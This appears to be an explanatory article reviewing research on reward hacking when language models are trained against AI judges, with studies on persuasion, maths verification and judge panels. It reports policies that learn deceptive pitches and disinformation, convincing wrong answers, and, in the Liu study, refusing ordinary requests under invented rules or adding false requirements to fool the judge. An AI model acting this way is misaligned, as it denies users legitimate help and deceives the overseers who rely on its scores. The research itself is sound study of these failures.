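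The table matches each gain with the misconduct of the same model, using text feedback throughout.

| Task and model | Win rate against original model | Type of misconduct | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Deceptive pitch | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Deceptive pitch | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
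| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |

The test set for each task had 1,024 sources, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to three or four extra pitches, from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be chance. But Llama invented fewer numbers as it became more popular, and Qwen's pitches became more deceptive while winning almost no extra customers. Training a model on messages chosen at random would help separate the effect of competition from that of the extra training.

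The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive pitches still increased by an average of 18%, and populist language by an average of 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. But they couldn't check the claims either. A real customer whose silicone case turned out to be plastic could return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented details.

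*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in a much larger study of real people, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. One method of making the models more persuasive generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one a reward model rated most persuasive. Another told the model to provide facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion also made those claims less accurate. The models weren't competing with each other, so rewarding persuasion may be enough to reduce accuracy.

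### An answer key the judge never sees

Exploitation is easier to measure in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026) used a *hidden-anchor audit*. The anchor is a set of known answers that the judge never sees and that, as in DeepMind's debate experiment, serve only to measure accuracy.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, then judged its own answers without an answer key. The model learned through DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou tested it on 1,319 new problems. The share of answers accepted by the judge had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but the share of correct answers had stayed at about 0.20.

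The gap between these two numbers is

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × F − accuracy × M

Here F is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and M is the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, which is 0.80 for a policy that is right 20% of the time. In these runs, the gap reached 0.74. The policy made about as many mistakes as before, but its mistakes became more convincing to the judge. In one run, F rose from 0.65 to 0.91. When Zhou used the same algorithm but rewarded correct answers, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about three points.

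The setup made the policy unusually easy to corrupt. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and requiring a short, structured answer. When the models could reason at length, they solved 76% to 88% of the problems and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. Even with low accuracy, the failure did not always occur. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

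### Why three judges were little better than one

Zhou also had judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, assess the trained policy's answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. The strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only two percentage points. These figures come from the mildest of three runs, and the panel's acceptance rate averaged 65% across all three.

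Extra judges help when they make different mistakes. Suppose that half of all wrong answers look plausible, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer only 12.5% of the time. Here they do so 36.5% of the time, because plausible answers tend to fool all of them. If training then made 90% of the wrong answers plausible, all three judges would accept 66% of the wrong answers.

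Zhou proves more generally that if every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, no voting rule that counts approvals in an answer's favour can reject the answers that all the judges find convincing. A policy trained to satisfy one judge moves towards those answers even if the other judges weren't used in its training.

Using the whole panel as the reward increased the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%, and accuracy did not change.

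### Answering before judging

Telling the judge to solve each problem before scoring did not help much, since it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer first, and could accept the policy's answer only if the two matched, it accepted 1.2% of them. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. It therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets problems wrong, which was about 7% of the time. The first judge accepted them 72% of the time, so it was not really solving the problems independently, despite its instructions.

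Part of the improvement may have come from giving the judge more room to reason. The scoring judge could write at most 256 tokens and had to give its score before its explanation. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

When Zhou used an independent solver's verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. This stopped the exploitation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics did not improve. This method also requires a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, writing a solution first made an 8-billion-parameter judge harder to fool but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly easier. An essay has no single answer to match, so a judge that wrote its own essay first would still have to decide which essay was better.

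### Better judges and better deception

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to fool, using general requests with no answer key. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the strong model's reasoning. The researchers then trained a policy using each judge's scores as the reward and had the strong model assess the results.

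Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges soon showed the usual signs of reward hacking. Their training scores approached the maximum while the scores the strong model gave them fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With the reasoning judges, the strong model's scores for the policies rose too, slowly at first and much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from the best-scoring policy, which was based on Llama-3.1-8B. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary request, invented a rule that prohibited it, and added a note praising the refusal. The strong model treated the invented rules as real, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about the trick.

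The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Policies based on two other models scored lower, so the result may depend on the starting model.

In another experiment, the judge compared attempts in pairs, and each attempt's reward was its win rate against the rest of its group. The average reward is always one half, so it can't show whether the policy is getting worse, as with the two travel planners. To track progress, Liu and colleagues compared the policy with a fixed rival, GPT-4o, and the policy's win rate rose. But the policy had learned a different deception, adding to the user's request false requirements that its own answer met and the rival's did not. It scored 90.8% on creative writing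 and 86.2% on a set of difficult requests.

Testing the judges in advance did not predict which would be safe. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used written rubrics agreed with the strong model slightly more closely than an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.897 against 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the strong model's scores fell for the policy trained with the rubric judge and rose for the one trained with the reasoning judge. The tests used ordinary answers, whereas training pushes the policy toward unusual ones.

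Reasoning judges that had not imitated the strong model's reasoning did not produce this success. Imitation may have passed on the strong model's weaknesses along with its strengths, so that a policy that learned to fool the copy could also fool the original. The strong model was also only a judge, and its scores did not distinguish good answers from successful deceptions, though a person could tell immediately by reading a few outputs.

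### Known answers on one prompt in a hundred

A few reliable checks may be enough to prevent exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, January 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics by asking the same model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes".

At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost matching RLVR with known answers. But with further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions were full of empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the answer over and over.

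The early success differs from Zhou's results, probably because this policy could write out its reasoning, which gave it more ability to draw on. The collapse also makes Zhou's formula less reassuring about accurate models. A policy that is right 90% of the time has a maximum gap of 0.10, but that maximum grows as training makes the policy less accurate. Zhou's experiments were short, and accuracy barely changed in them.

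Rentschler and Roberts tried two remedies. The first averaged the rewards from four different models, which smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse. The second showed the correct answer to the evaluator, but never to the policy, on a fraction of the prompts.

| Evaluation | Accuracy in long training |
|---|---|
| The model's own verdicts | Collapses |
| Average of four models' verdicts | Collapses |
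| Own verdicts, with the correct answer shown on 1% of prompts | Declines slightly |
| Own verdicts, with the correct answer shown on 10% of prompts | Stays stable |

The researchers suggest that the known answers keep the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting. Another possible explanation is the logarithm in the reward, which heavily penalizes wrong answers that the evaluator catches. Suppose an empty assurance raises the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on ordinary prompts, but leads the policy to give a wrong answer. The assurance gains log(0.99 / 0.90), or about 0.1. If the evaluator has the correct answer, the probability might fall from 0.99 to 0.001, a loss of 6.9. With known answers on 10% of prompts, the average loss is 0.69 and the average gain is 0.09, so the trick lowers the total reward. With known answers on 1%, the average loss is 0.07, so the trick still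 raises the reward slightly.

Two features of the method would make this possible. The policy can't distinguish prompts that have a known answer from those that don't, so it can't exploit the judge only on the latter. The algorithm also doesn't divide rewards by the group's spread, so a large penalty stays large. Ordinary GRPO does divide by the spread, so it might need more known answers.

The experiment covered only school mathematics, and a longer run might still have found a way around the 10%. In a later test, the researchers trained a model on questions about written passages, rewarding it both for matching the known answer and for giving an answer that the evaluator judged the passage to support. The second criterion has no answer key. On a separate test of whether models follow a passage even when it contradicts common knowledge, the model scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% when training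 used only the known answers. But average accuracy on the original kinds of questions fell from 62.1% to 57.0%.

People could fact-check a random sample of essays or travel plans and heavily penalize any invented claims they found. That would discourage fabrication without checking every one. It would do less about matters of taste, such as dull writing.
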